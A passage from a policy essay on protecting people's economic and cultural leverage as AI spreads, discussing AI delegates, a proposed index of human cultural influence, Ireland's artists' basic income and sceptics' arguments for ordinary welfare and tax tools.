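Delegates also can't offer anything their users don't have. A delegate might get a tenant a fair rent while landlords need tenants, but it has little to offer once a data centre will pay ten times as much for the land. Rich people may buy better delegates, and suppliers could influence what their delegates ask for.

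In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind reported on a related use of AI in politics. Its system drafted statements of common ground for groups of British people, who preferred them to human mediators' statements 56 per cent of the time. This suggests that AI can help people agree on what they want, but it doesn't show that a government or company would then act on that agreement.

### Keeping culture varied

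Sahoo proposes the most detailed safeguards for culture. Regulators would score human influence between 0 and 1 on four things: who makes what people watch and read, who selects it, whom people spend time with, and how varied AI-made culture is. They would then combine the scores into an index using a weighted average. If a country scored 0.97, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.80 with equal weights, its index would be about 0.77, and the 0.40 for selection would suggest a problem with recommendation software.

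Citizens chosen by lot would set the weights and make binding rules for each kind of AI system. For AI companions, they might ban designs that exploit loneliness, or require the system to direct dependent users towards human help. New kinds of system would need approval before release, and an international body would stop companies from escaping to countries with weaker rules.

Sahoo proposes a compulsory review whenever any of the four scores falls by more than a set amount within a year. This could miss the gradual decline it is meant to catch. If the limit were 5 points out of 100, a score that fell by 4 points every year would lose 40 points in a decade without starting a review. A second limit, measured from a fixed starting year, would solve this.

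Approval before release would also delay useful products and give the state more say over culture. Sahoo admits that organised groups could capture the citizens' assemblies and that some communities might freely choose more AI. The rules would be hard for one country to enforce alone, because songs and chatbots cross borders easily.

Paying people to make things avoids much of this, since it forbids nothing. In 2022 Ireland began giving 2,000 artists, chosen at random, €325 a week for three years. They spent more time on their art than a comparison group did, and the government has decided to continue the scheme. Ireland didn't design the scheme to protect culture from AI. It leads artists to make more work but doesn't ensure that anyone sees that work, and it leaves the artists dependent on a state payment.

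### Could ordinary policy be enough?

Sceptics think governments can manage with the tools they already have. *How to Count AIs* points out that someone must receive the income from automation, so governments can tax it and give more to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes may do less damage than taxes on people, because AI systems have no obvious desire to trade work for leisure. People would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

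CBS News describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks if the jobless rate reached 8.5 per cent. Like a protective relay at a power station, a measure like this is attractive because it works without anyone having to establish the cause. It helps people whether they lost their jobs to AI or to an ordinary recession, and costs little if neither happens.

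Early restrictions, by contrast, could be very expensive. If they cut annual economic growth from 3 per cent to 2, people would be about a quarter poorer after 30 years than without them. They might also wait longer for new medicines. The economist Raghuram Rajan sees little AI in mainstream business so far, and complains that his own bank has no chatbot that can handle a routine transfer without a person's help. He still wants governments to tax companies' use of AI and reward those that retrain staff, according to NDTV Profit's *Tax AI Token Use, Reward Training*.

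The sceptics are right that governments shouldn't give up large benefits on the present evidence. But ordinary welfare policy protects people's incomes without protecting the leverage they use to defend those incomes. Some reply that people will keep their votes, but that helps only if votes still count when the state needs little else from voters, which is the point in dispute.

Governments can adopt some protections now and prepare others to take effect later. A broad tax on business use of AI would be costly if it came too early, but legislators can write it now with a rate that stays near zero until unemployment rises. Keeping people in the police, training junior staff and withholding property rights from AI cost much less today, and these practices would be difficult to restore after a generation without them.
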